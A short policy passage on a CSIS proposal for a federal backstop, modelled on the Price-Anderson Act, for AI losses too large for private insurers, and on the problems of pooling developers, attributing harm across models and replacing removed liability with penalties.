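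CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal scheme, like the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents, to cover AI losses too large for private insurers. Nuclear insurers know how many reactors they cover and where each one is. A pool of American AI developers would leave out foreign competitors and anonymous people who alter open-weight models, but its members could still face claims after a disaster caused by one of those outsiders' models. Investigators might also be unable to tell which model helped an attacker who had used several.

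A federal scheme would need other penalties to replace the liability it removed. The Price-Anderson Act provides such penalties for contractors at the Energy Department's nuclear sites. The government pays all the damages from an accident there, but the department can fine contractors for safety violations, and employees who knowingly break the rules can face criminal charges.
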